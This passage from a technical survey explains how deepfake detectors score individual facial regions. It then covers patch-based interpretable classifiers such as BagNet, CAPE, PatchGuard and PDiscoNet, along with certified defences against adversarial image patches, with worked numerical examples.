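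Combining the regions improved detection by varying amounts. On FaceForensics++, each region alone had an AUROC of about 0.94, and the combination reached 0.97. On the second version of Celeb-DF, the eyes scored 0.85 and 0.86, the mouth 0.90 and the combination 0.91. The mouth also scored higher than the eyes on the first version of Celeb-DF, where Tolosana and colleagues had found the eyes much better. The two studies used different patches and classifiers and divided the videos differently, so a ranking of facial regions may depend more on the detector than on the fakes.

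*Face2Parts* (Uddin, Tasnim and Oh, 2026) describes a system that also processes the lips, the nose and each eye separately, along with the face and the whole frame. The system joins their features, the lists of numbers inside the network, before it classifies, so it produces no scores for individual parts. In the paper's preliminary tests on three sets of fakes, a detector did better with the lips alone than with the whole face. One of these sets consisted of complete face swaps, so a detector that works best on the lips isn't necessarily detecting altered lips.

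### A score for a face that nobody analysed

Sometimes a region is missing because the person has turned away or covered their mouth. In *SFANet*, Ahire, Muley and colleagues (2025) tested a component, FaceCropSwin, that first checks for both eyes, both eyebrows and both lips. If it finds all six, it makes one crop of the eyes and eyebrows, which usually includes the nose, and another of the lips and chin. Each crop goes to its own network, and the component averages the two probabilities. If any of the six is missing, it outputs 0.5 without analysing either crop.

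Ahire and colleagues intend the 0.5 to mean "indeterminate" and to be a reason to use another model. But someone who sees only the number can't distinguish it from a finding that the evidence is balanced, because FaceCropSwin would also output 0.5 if both networks output 0.5, or if the eyes scored 0.95 and the mouth 0.05. An entry such as "not assessed" would avoid the confusion.

The default score also favours "real". High scores mean "real" in SFANet, and the training set had about five fakes for every real picture, so the base rate for "real" was only 0.16. The team later lowered the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 because its models scored real pictures too low. Under that rule, a face that FaceCropSwin never analysed counts as real. With the new cut-off, FaceCropSwin's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 85.2%, while the six other models in the comparison all improved. The default scores may partly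 explain the drop, but Ahire and colleagues don't report how many pictures received them.

The final version of SFANet leaves out FaceCropSwin. It still checks for the six features, but only to choose which whole-face networks to use, and it reached an accuracy of 96.1%. This approach handles missing parts more sensibly but produces no part scores.

### RLDF: fakes with only one altered region

To find out how detectors handle fakes in which most of the face is real, Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, built a collection of more than two million such pictures. They took 1,000 pairs of videos from FaceForensics++ and used eight face-swapping programs to put the face from one video onto the person in the other. They then copied only the chosen region of the swapped face back onto the original frame:

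new pixel = M × swapped pixel + (1 − M) × original pixel

M is 1 inside the region, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a softened edge. A program that labels facial features in the original frame determines the region. In the eye-only fakes, only the eyes are swapped, and the rest of the face is unchanged except along the blended edge.

Reddy and Das tested twelve existing detectors, all trained only on FaceForensics++, under three protocols. Protocol 1 uses five older collections, including Celeb-DF. Protocol 2 uses fakes from eight generators in the DF40 collection. Protocol 3 uses RLDF itself and is the source of all the accuracies in the table. Each accuracy is a simple average of the separate results Reddy and Das give for the eight face-swapping programs. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

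| Detector (Protocol 3) | Eyes only | Nose only | Mouth only | Full face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 64% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| F3Net | 62% | 66% | 67% | 70% |
| RECCE | 64% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| SBI | 66% | 67% | 64% | 85% |
| LGrad | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| UCF | 69% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| FatFormer | 57% | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| FreqNet | 37% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| ProDet | 75% | 78% | 78% | 83% |
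| DFD-FCG | 62% | 61% | 64% | 72% |
| Effort | 71% | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| ForAda | 71% | 74% | 73% | 84% |
| Average of the twelve | 62% | 64% | 65% | 72% |

Reddy and Das report a drop of up to 10 percentage points in accuracy when the altered area shrinks from the full face to one region, which fits these averages. They also describe the drop as one from Protocol 1 to Protocol 3, but in their results nine of the twelve detectors have a higher AUROC under Protocol 3. ProDet's, for example, rises from 0.75 to 0.89. One likely reason is that RLDF's videos come from the same collection as the training videos, although the people in the test set are different.

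Accuracy depends as much on the face-swapping program as on the region. Under Protocol 3, ForAda's accuracy on eye-only fakes is 88% when they come from E4S, a program that leaves visible boundaries, and 60% when they come from SimSwap. Detectors don't always do better when more of the face is altered. With the program GHOST, RECCE classifies 72% of the pictures correctly when only the mouth is fake and 57% when the full face is. Reddy and Das warn that detectors may respond to traces of the copying step instead of the swap itself. If so, they may do worse on fakes from software that alters a single region directly.

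Reddy and Das also built a detector, MCA, which gives a forgery score to each of 256 patches of the picture. It gives more weight to patches with high scores, then combines the result with an average over the whole picture. When only the eyes are fake, the high scores cluster around them, even though each training picture was labeled only as real or fake as a whole. However, a network mixes information from the entire picture before the patches are scored, so a patch's score may partly reflect other parts of the picture.

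The most retrained version of MCA averages 93% accuracy on full swaps under Protocol 3, but only 68% on eyes, 70% on noses and 64% on mouths. Without guidance from the patch scores, its overall accuracy under Protocol 3 falls from 76% to 61%. Reddy and Das conclude that detecting partial fakes requires finding the altered area. But the AUROC falls only from 0.86 to 0.85, so the detector still ranks fakes above real pictures almost as well. The patch scores seem mainly to put the probabilities on the right side of the cut-off.

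### What a verdict of "real" is worth

Effort's Protocol 3 results indicate roughly how far to trust its verdict that a picture is real. On most E4S fakes, its accuracy levels off at 90%, although its scores separate real and fake pictures almost perfectly. If half the test pictures are real, Effort probably catches nearly all these fakes but wrongly flags about 20% of the real pictures. If every test used the same real pictures, its accuracy figures imply that it misses about 9% of full swaps on average and about 41% of mouth-only fakes.

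Suppose a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and Effort classifies it as real. If all the fakes are full swaps, the probability that the picture is real rises from 0.50 to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.09), or 0.90. If the fakes have only a swapped mouth, it rises to 0.66. When the mouths come from BlendFace, the program whose fakes are hardest to detect overall, Effort's accuracy is 57%. It then misses about 66% of the fakes, so the probability rises only to 0.55 and the verdict is of little use, although the user sees the same "real" label in all three cases.

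Separate detectors for each region might do better, but averaging their scores could hide a single suspicious region. Flagging the picture if any region looks fake would avoid this but raise more false alarms. If each of three detectors wrongly flags 10% of real faces, independently of the others, this rule wrongly flags about 27%.

Checking the picture by eye may not help much. Reddy and Das showed 37 untrained people 14 fakes that MCA had missed and asked them to rate each from 0 (completely real) to 5 (completely fake). The average rating was 2.34. The survey included no real pictures, so it is unclear whether people would have rated those lower.

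### Region-by-region descriptions in words

Other systems explain their classifications in sentences. In *Fake-in-Facext*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that accepts images as well as text. It describes the flaws in a fake one facial region at a time and marks the pixels where it locates each flaw. Its vocabulary includes 112 small regions, such as the iris of the left eye or the middle of an eyebrow.

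The training texts came from other language models. Qin and colleagues compared real photographs pixel by pixel with versions edited in FaceApp and marked the 5% of pixels that had changed most in each pair. They listed the regions with enough marked pixels and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the edited picture, a map of the marked pixels and the list. They told GPT-4o that the face was fake, required one sentence about each listed region and forbade any mention of the map. ChatGPT combined the sentences into longer descriptions.

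The locations in these texts are fairly reliable because they come from a comparison with the original. The flaws are less reliable because GPT-4o had to find fault with every region on the list, even if the change looked natural, and the prompt suggested typical faults, such as overly smooth skin or missing reflections in the eyes. The explanations cover only FaceApp edits, because face swaps change many pixels without leaving a visible flaw there.

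The finished model classifies 95.5% of test pictures correctly as real or fake. Its explanations are less exact. When it describes a whole face, the areas it marks overlap with the reference areas by 29.6% (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover), which for areas of equal size means that each shares a little under half of its pixels with the other. Qin and colleagues score the wording of the explanations by its similarity to the reference texts, so a good score means that the model writes much like GPT-4o and ChatGPT did when they already knew the answer.

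Training on the explanation and localisation tasks reduced the model's error rate from 0.90% to 0.30% on FaceApp fakes, but only from 29.3% to 28.6% on other kinds. Learning where the flaws are may therefore help the model detect fakes of a familiar kind. This doesn't show that the model's text about a particular picture gives the reasons for its verdict, because the model could describe the nose after relying on the hair. *Omni-Fake* (2026) reports that without the training rewards for good explanations, the explanations became much worse but detection hardly changed.

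Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026), in *Explaining Without Forgetting*, tried to connect the two more closely. They feed a language model the internal values of a separate deepfake detector for each location in the picture, so that a sentence about the mouth can draw on the detector's information about the mouth. But the model gives its verdict, for example "The image looks fake", before the explanation. Language models write one word at a time, so the verdict can influence the explanation but not the reverse.

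Apostolidis and colleagues judge the explanations by their similarity to those in DD-VQA, a collection in which three people per picture answered questions about the skin, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. This measures plausibility, because the people described what they saw in the picture without knowing what the detector had computed.

Even plausible descriptions can be false. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites studies in which language models justified a verdict with distortions that weren't in the picture. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) found that accurate classification doesn't guarantee explanations based on the right visual evidence. According to *EviDet* (2026), existing methods don't explicitly test whether a prediction is based on the cues given in its explanation.

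The data for Fake-in-Facext would allow such a test, because an original exists for every edited photograph. If the text gives the nose as a reason for the verdict, a researcher could restore the original nose and see how far the probability of "fake" falls, much as in a masking test. If it hardly falls, the nose may still be a clue that other clues duplicate. RLDF could help test whether the descriptions are true, since any flaws a model reports in the eyes of a mouth-only fake are in unaltered eyes.

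## BagNets and CAPE: patch scores that add up to the decision

A BagNet is an image classifier that computes its verdict only from scores for small square windows of a picture. The scores therefore show which windows the verdict came from, whereas a written explanation of a deepfake verdict can mention the nose even if the verdict came from the hair. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNets in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. The name comes from "bag of words", an older way of sorting documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. A BagNet similarly ignores where the windows are in the picture.

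### One set of logits per window

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field, the area of the picture that a value in the network can depend on. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives this area as 483 by 483 pixels for the last layers of ResNet-50, which is larger than the whole picture, usually 224 by 224. In a BagNet the area is 33 by 33, 17 by 17 or 9 by 9 pixels, depending on the version.

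The network turns each window into 2,048 numbers and computes a logit for every class as a weighted sum of them. It then averages each class's logits over all the windows and applies softmax to the averages:

logit(c) = [s(1,c) + s(2,c) + … + s(N,c)] / N

Here s(i,c) is window i's logit for class c, and N is the number of windows. If the windows are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a picture has 24 rows of 24 windows, so N is 576. Neighbouring windows overlap heavily, but each window's logits depend only on the pixels inside it.

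Each term s(i,c)/N is therefore both a standalone score and a contribution score. The two usually differ. The toy classifier, for example, needs only one feline part, so removing just the eyes doesn't lower its score. In a BagNet, the eyes add the same amount to the logit of "cat" whether or not the nose is already enough to classify the image. They still change the probability less when it is already close to one, because softmax flattens out there.

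### From windows to parts

A part's score is the sum of the terms for all windows whose centres lie inside the part's outline. A person or another program must supply the outline, because a BagNet does not identify parts such as eyes.

This works best with the difference between two classes' scores, since a window that gives 30 to both "cat" and "dog" doesn't help to tell them apart. The table uses a made-up picture of a cat whose eyes and nose are each 24 pixels square and whose mouth is slightly wider.

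| | Windows | Average lead of "cat" over "dog" | Contribution to the final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 18 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Nose | 9 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Mouth | 12 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 537 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Whole picture | 576 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

With only these two classes, a lead of 3.25 gives "cat" a probability of 0.96. The table also includes a row for the remainder, which many part lists leave out. Adding up the rows shows that nearly a third of the evidence comes from outside the three parts.

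The sum is exact, but the label "eyes" is approximate because the windows also cover pixels around the eyes. The nine windows centred in one eye cover 49 by 49 pixels, and the eye fills 24% of that area. The rest may be fur, brow or the bridge of the nose. Counting only windows that lie entirely inside the eye's outline isn't possible, because a 33-pixel window doesn't fit inside a 24-pixel eye. Smaller windows would help but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

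The opposite problem is that many windows centred elsewhere include some of the eye. Xiang and colleagues give the largest number of windows, counted in one direction, that a square of p pixels can touch:

number of windows = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

With a window size of r = 33 and a distance of s = 8 between windows, the eye overlaps up to (24 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 7 windows in each direction. Up to 49 windows therefore contain part of the eye, and 40 of them count towards something else. Covering the eye could change the scores of all 49, and the covered windows' scores wouldn't drop to zero, because a BagNet gives logits to a blank square too. A contribution of 1.25 is an exact share of the sum, but it doesn't predict the result of a masking test.

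Averaging also discards the arrangement of the parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels gives a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle. A cat's face with the eyes below the mouth would score almost the same as a normal one, because only the windows that straddle two parts would differ. This would seriously limit a system like DeepGestalt. If a patient's eyes are more than 33 pixels apart, no window contains both, so no score can reflect the distance between them.

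### How close BagNets come to ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNets on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 17-pixel windows, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 80.5% of the pictures, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. With 33-pixel windows, the figure was 87.6%, not far below the 90.1% of VGG-16, an ordinary network.

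The gap is larger if only the first answer counts. Xiang and colleagues report 56.5% accuracy for a BagNet with 17-pixel windows and 76.1% for ResNet-50. On ImageNette, a subset of ten classes, the two reach 95.9% and 99.6%, so how much accuracy small windows lose depends heavily on the number of classes. BagNets are also slower, at about 155 pictures a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less between layers.

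Ordinary networks may work more like BagNets than their design suggests. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that kept the local detail but lost the overall shapes. People found these much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The areas that matter to a BagNet evidently matter to ResNet-50 as well. When Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that a BagNet with 17-pixel windows scored highest, about 13% of the picture, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. Hiding squares chosen by the best of four attribution methods with full access to ResNet-50 lowered it only to 0.38.

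In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) trained an ordinary network on random crops, gave each crop the label of its whole picture, and averaged the logits of all crops at test time. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, the network reached 84.2% accuracy with crops of 8 by 8 pixels. Its heat maps were nearly identical to those of a network trained on whole pictures. Madala and colleagues conclude that networks trained on whole pictures also learn to label patches, so their decisions can be explained with no loss of accuracy.

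That conclusion seems too strong. Similar heat maps show that two networks respond to similar areas, but they don't show that the second network's scores add up or that each score depends on a single patch. Brendel and Bethge tested addition directly by hiding squares one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was worse in deeper and more accurate networks, so we can't use a BagNet's sum to explain those networks.

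### Class activation maps

Many ordinary networks do have scores that add up, though with much larger receptive fields. ResNet-50, for example, ends by averaging its features over a grid of locations, 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel picture, and applying one weighted sum per class. The result is the same if the network applies the weights at each location first and averages afterwards:

logit(c) = average over all locations i of [M(i,c) + b(c)]

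M(i,c) is the sum of the features at location i, each multiplied by its weight for class c, and b(c) is a constant for that class. The values of M for one class form its class activation map (CAM), which programs usually display as a heat map over the picture.

The values in the displayed map no longer add up to the class's score, because the display normally sets negative values to zero and rescales each class's map so that its highest value is 1. A viewer can see which areas matter most for "husky" but can't compare them with the map for "malamute" or work out how much any area contributed.

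Later variants of CAM work with networks that have more layers after the grid, and most of them give each feature a single weight for the whole picture. As a result, the heat map can highlight places that the network ignores. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that had no access to the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about 24% of the picture. The heat maps still highlighted objects there. This can't happen with a map whose values add up to the logit, because a location that the classifier ignores contributes nothing to the sum.

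### CAPE: regional values as probabilities

The location scores in a CAM add up only for logits, not for probabilities. Suppose a picture has two locations. The first gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" 0, and the second gives "cat" 1 and "dog" 2. The average logits are 2.5 and 1, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.82. Applying softmax at each location first gives "cat" 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63. Applying softmax to each location therefore doesn't split the 0.82 exactly between them.

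Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, get round this by changing the classifier. They take the same map values and let each location's share of the probability be the product of two numbers:

P(i,c) = p(c at i) × w(i)

The first is the softmax over classes at location i, such as the 0.98 above. The second is the location's weight, which is found by averaging each location's logits across classes and then taking a softmax of these averages over all locations. In the example, the average logits are 2 and 1.5, so the weights are 0.622 and 0.378.

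| | Cat | Dog | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0.611 | 0.011 | 0.622 |
| Location 2 | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.378 |
| Whole picture | 0.713 | 0.287 | 1 |

All four values are probabilities, and each column adds up to the output. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, had earlier treated the location of the decisive cue as a hidden variable. Their model, as written in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is the same kind of product. It multiplies the probability of a class given a location by the probability of that location.

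The output for "cat" is 0.71 instead of 0.82, so CAPE explains its own decisions and not those of the original network, as Chowdhury and colleagues state. They trained CAPE to imitate the original classifier, which reduced the difference but didn't remove it. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 was right 76.1% of the time, and a CAPE layer fitted to it was right 74.4% of the time. The two gave the same answer for 88% of the pictures.

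CAPE is also much less confident. Its answers on ImageNet had an average probability of 47%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network. A version trained together with the network from the start averaged only 7%, although it was slightly more accurate than the fitted one. A part score of 0.02 may therefore be large or small depending on the version, so it is safer to compare classes within one picture. Even a narrow lead between two classes can conceal strong evidence on both sides. In one photograph of a husky, CAPE gave "husky" 12.8% and "malamute" 10.9%. The five locations most in favour of the husky added 5.9 percentage points to its lead, and the five most in favour of the malamute reduced it by 4.8.

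Chowdhury and colleagues also added up the values by part, as one might for eyes, nose and mouth. Their images showed single white blood cells from healthy people and from patients with a form of leukaemia, and another network outlined the nucleus and the cytoplasm around it. In the fitted version of CAPE, locations outside the cell accounted for 65% of the total probability and the nucleus for 12%, which may be partly because the area outside the cell is the largest. The fitted version and the version trained from the start were about equally accurate, but the nucleus favoured leukaemia by 5.3 points on average in the version trained from the start and favoured neither diagnosis in the fitted one.

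CAPE's maps don't show that it mostly ignored the cell, because the network mixes information from different places before the scores are added, so exact addition doesn't remove context leakage. The pictures are about 352 pixels wide with the cell in the middle, so with a receptive field of 483 pixels, even a value in the corner can depend on the nucleus. The leakage may be weaker than this suggests, since Xiang and colleagues note that a pixel's influence drops quickly away from the centre of the receptive field. In transformers, a newer type of network, every location can draw on every other one, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that the maps spread over the whole picture. Blanking out everything around the cell would be a more direct test. Expert judgement wouldn't settle the question, because three blood specialists who rated 153 of the pictures matched the true diagnosis only 48 to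 60% of the time.

### What a sticker can do to the average

Small receptive fields can also help defend against adversarial patches, which are small areas, such as a printed sticker, where an attacker can change every pixel by any amount. A sticker 32 pixels square covers about 2% of a 224-pixel-square picture. In a BagNet with 33-pixel windows spaced 8 pixels apart, the sticker can touch (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 windows in each direction, or 64 of the 576 windows (11%). The scores of the other 512 don't change.

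This is not enough protection by itself, because nothing limits the size of the logits. If "cat" leads by an average of 3.25 in the 512 untouched windows, its total lead is 1,664. The attacker can cancel that by making "cat" trail by 26 in each of the other 64. Logits of this size are not unusual, since the eye windows in the earlier example had leads of 40. Xiang and colleagues found that successful stickers produce extremely large values. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a sticker is also within the receptive field of most locations, and one covering 3% of the picture made 99.9% of ImageNet predictions wrong.

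A single location could decide CAPE's whole output, even though CAPE's probabilities can't exceed one. If the locations had equal weights, none could contribute more than its share. But CAPE computes the weights with a softmax over locations, so raising one location's average logit by 10 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 22,000.

### Clipping and masking the windows

Clipped BagNet, an early defence, squeezes each window's logits into the range from −1 to 1 before adding them up. Xiang and colleagues give the function as tanh(0.05 × logit − 1), which turns a logit of 40 into 0.76 and a logit of 0 into −0.76. Each window the sticker touches can then add at most 2 to a wrong class's lead over the correct class, so 64 touched windows can add at most 128. If the correct class leads by more than 128 in the untouched windows for every possible position of the sticker, no sticker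 of that size can change the answer. This guarantee also holds against adaptive attacks, because it does not depend on how the attacker designs the sticker.

Clipping need not reduce accuracy much. Brendel and Bethge replaced each window's logit with 0 or 1, depending on a threshold, and for some thresholds the top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original. But the guarantee requires evidence spread widely over the picture, so a picture with nearly all its evidence in the eyes, nose and mouth is hard to protect, even though its decision is easy to explain. If "dog" scores 0 in every window of the earlier example, clipping leaves "cat" with a total lead of about 63, far short of the 128 needed.

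PatchGuard removes suspicious windows instead. For each class, it sets negative logits to zero, then deletes the block of windows with the most evidence for that class. The block is as large as the area a sticker can affect. If an attacker creates very strong evidence for "dog" in one place, PatchGuard deletes it, and weaker evidence can at most replace what the deletion removes elsewhere. The evidence for "dog" therefore can't exceed what the untouched windows provided. The correct class may lose two blocks, one to the sticker and one to the deletion. If it still wins for every position of the sticker, no sticker of that size can change the answer.

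With its standard settings, PatchGuard deletes the strongest block from every picture, including harmless ones. On ImageNette this lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it matters more for a list of part scores. If the strongest block for "cat" contains the eyes, they contribute nothing to the final score, but a list taken from the original BagNet would still credit them with the deleted evidence.

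*DetectorGuard* (2021) uses a BagNet with clipping to protect programs that locate objects. It notes that PatchGuard's masking gives only limited protection against several stickers at once.

### Guarantees without small windows

More recent defences mostly hide parts of the picture instead of parts of the score map. The best known, PatchCleanser, masks one square area at a time, choosing the areas so that any sticker will fall entirely inside at least one. If the answers disagree, it goes back to each mask that gave a minority answer and adds a second mask in every position. It accepts the minority answer if the classifier still gives it under all the second masks. If the classifier gives the right answer to the clean picture under every pair of masks, then a mask that covers the sticker will produce the right answer, and adding a second mask won't change it. A wrong answer will then be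 rejected, because one of the second masks will cover the sticker and produce the right answer.

This works with any classifier, so designers can choose a network as accurate as they like. The table gives ImageNet results for a sticker covering about 2% of the picture. The results come from Xiang and colleagues, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Guaranteed accuracy is the share of clean test pictures that the system classifies correctly and for which its guarantee holds.

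| Defence | What it limits | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Each window's logits | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard with a BagNet | Strongest block of windows | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Areas of the picture | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, a faster successor | Areas of the picture | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Areas of the picture | 81.3% | 39.5% |
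| CertMask | Areas of the picture | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask's lead may not be real. The method uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly six cover any sticker. When the predictions differ, it returns a class that gets exactly six votes. If a seventh mask covers most of the sticker and also leads to the right prediction, the right class gets seven votes, and CertMask instead returns the majority class, which the attacker may control. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every sticker, but that doesn't seem to rule this case out.

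MRCert gives up some guaranteed accuracy on clean pictures so that it can guarantee answers for some pictures that already have a sticker, since a user can't know whether one is there. PatchCURE's test requires every masked answer to match the unmasked one, so it always fails if the sticker has changed the unmasked answer. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks. In tests with 16-pixel stickers on ImageNet, it returned the right answer with a guarantee for 35.1% of the pictures that had fooled the underlying classifier, while PatchCURE did so for none.

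*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser's method fails on traffic signs unless the classifier was trained on images with the same pairs of masks.

All these guarantees cover the predicted class but not the part scores. A sticker over a cat's eye could push the eye's score in a Clipped BagNet from nearly 1 to nearly −1 while the system still correctly classifies the picture as "cat". The guarantees also don't cover slight changes to the whole picture, like those Goodfellow and colleagues used, because such changes affect all 576 windows.

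### Why a window scores as it does

A BagNet adds up the scores of small windows to reach its decision, so we know exactly how much each window contributed. This can reveal bad reasons for a decision that a list of sensible parts would hide. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the windows with the most evidence for "tench", a large freshwater fish, they often found human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to hold up a tench for the camera, so fingers are a good clue to the class. In another picture, the network mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's when only a small window is visible.

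The scores alone didn't explain why fingers counted as evidence for tench. Brendel and Bethge had to look at the highest-scoring windows from many pictures, including pictures of other classes, and then at typical photographs of tench. This works best if the windows have something obvious in common. A 33-by-33-pixel colour window contains 3,267 values, which pass through dozens of layers before the scores are added, and that part of a BagNet is as hard to interpret as any other deep network. A high score for a cat's eye could come from the slit pupil, the surrounding fur or the sharp focus photographers give to eyes, and in all three cases the scores would still add up exactly to the decision.

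## Region grouping and PEEB: networks that find the parts and weigh them

A BagNet scores small windows of an image, so someone has to outline the eyes or the beak separately. With region grouping, the classifier finds the parts itself. Huang and Li (2020), in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*, built a network that divides an image into parts, gives each part a weight and then predicts the class. It has to learn parts such as the beak from training images that have only whole-image labels, such as "Yellow-headed Blackbird".

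### Sorting pixels into unlabelled parts

The network is a modified ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. It turns the picture into a grid of locations and describes each location by a list of numbers, its feature. Huang and Li's module stores one typical feature for each part, nine for faces and five for birds. It compares every location with these stored features and uses a softmax over the parts to turn the distances into shares:

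share of part k = e^(−d(k)²/2) / sum of e^(−d²/2) over all parts

Here d(k) is the distance between the location's feature and the stored feature for part k, divided by a scale that the network learns for that part. If the squared distances to three parts are 2, 4 and 8, the location belongs 70.5% to the first part, 26% to the second and 3.5% to the third. Training adjusts the stored features along with the rest of the network.

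The class labels don't require these groups to be beaks and wings, so Huang and Li added an assumption, or prior, about how often each part occurs. For each picture, the module slightly blurs the map of a part's shares and takes the highest value as the part's presence score. Under the prior, this score should nearly always be close to 0 or 1, because a part is either in the picture or not, so a graph of the scores is U-shaped. During training, the module sorts the presence scores from a batch of pictures, compares them with the sorted values that the prior predicts, and applies a penalty that grows with the gap between them.

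Under the prior for faces and birds, nearly every picture contains every part. For iNaturalist, which covers 5,089 species of animals, plants and other organisms, the prior's settings imply that a part appears in about two thirds of the pictures. In a batch of six pictures, a part should then have four presence scores near 1 and two near 0.

### Attention weights and contributions

The module summarises the features of each part, and a small sub-network gives each part an attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. For K parts, the logit of class c is:

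logit(c) = a(1) × s(1,c) + a(2) × s(2,c) + … + a(K) × s(K,c)

Here a(k) is the attention weight of part k, and s(k,c) is the score that the final linear classifier computes for class c from that part's features. A part's contribution to the logit is the product of the two, but Huang and Li's heat maps show only the attention weights, spread over the pixels of each part.

For faces, they trained a separate set of attention weights and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 40 attributes. In their examples, the mouth is the key region for "smiling", and the maps highlight the eyes for "narrow eyes" and the hair for "black hair". This looks sensible, but you can't tell from a high weight on the mouth whether it counted for or against a smile. The table shows a made-up face with three parts.

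| | Attention weight | Score for "smiling" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Eyes | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Hair | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Whole face | 1.00 | | 1.90 |

A logit of 1.90 gives "smiling" a probability of 0.87. The mouth has twice the weight of the eyes but contributes less than half as much. If the mouth's score were −4 and the weights stayed the same, the probability would fall to 0.25, but the heat map would not change.

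Even the mouth's contribution doesn't predict what happens when the mouth disappears, because the remaining weights still have to add up to one. If the eyes and hair keep their proportions, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the logit rises from 1.90 to 3.25. Removing the mouth would therefore make the network more confident of a smile, even though the mouth's contribution was positive.

The bird network uses a single set of weights for all 200 species, so the heat map for a picture is the same for every species. The map therefore can't explain why the network chose one blackbird species over another.

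### How well the learned parts match real ones

Huang and Li's network lost little or no accuracy by finding parts. On CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, it got the attributes right 91.5% of the time, the same as an ordinary ResNet-101. On CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, it was 87.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary network. On iNaturalist it did better than the ordinary network, 64.8% compared with 61.1%, but it often failed to form sensible parts. Huang and Li suspect that a single prior can't suit so many kinds of organism.

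They checked the parts on faces by fitting a linear formula that predicts the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth from the centres of the learned regions. The average error on new faces was 8.4% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 15.0% for the better of two earlier methods. Removing the prior on occurrence raised the error to 12.3%. Removing attention lowered it slightly, to 7.6%, and didn't change the accuracy, so the attention weights served only to explain the decision. The average error on birds was 11.5% of the size of the box around the bird.

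This test is rather lenient because the formula can use all nine centres at once. A region over the hair may help locate the mouth, so a small error doesn't show that any one region covers the mouth.

van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *PDiscoNet*, also used a stricter measure, normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 if the learned parts are unrelated to the annotated ones to 100 if they match perfectly. With four parts on faces, Huang and Li's network scored 57, while van der Klis and colleagues' own network, PDiscoNet, scored 76. Yet Huang and Li's network had the smaller landmark error, 8.8% compared with 11.1%.

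On birds, van der Klis and colleagues found that Huang and Li's network gave only two or three parts an attention weight above 0.1, even with 16 parts available. Most of the other parts lay on the background. The average weight among 16 parts is 0.06, so the parts below 0.1 may still have mattered in combination.

### PDiscoNet: dropping whole parts in training

PDiscoNet computes a score for every class from each part and averages the scores over the parts, without separate attention weights. A part's contribution is therefore its score divided by the number of parts, and it can be negative. Because of how PDiscoNet averages features, a part that covers twice as many locations gets scores twice as large if its features are otherwise the same.

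One part can easily dominate such a network. If the head alone identifies most birds, the network soon classifies its training pictures correctly from it, and the remaining errors are too small to teach the network much about wings or tails. Van der Klis and colleagues therefore drop whole parts at random at each training step. When the head is missing, the network can reduce its errors only by learning more from the other parts. The table shows the effect on CUB with eight parts.

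| Share of parts dropped | Match with annotated parts (0–100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.3 | 86.9% |
| 30% | 49.2 | 87.3% |
| 50% | 50.1 | 86.7% |
| 70% | 49.6 | 86.3% |
| 90% | 54.4 | 83.3% |

At 90%, often only one part remains, so each part has to identify the species alone. That should make each part's score more useful on its own, but the network learns less about how the parts complement each other, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. It may also make the parts redundant, so that hiding either the head or the wings changes little because the other is enough to identify the species.

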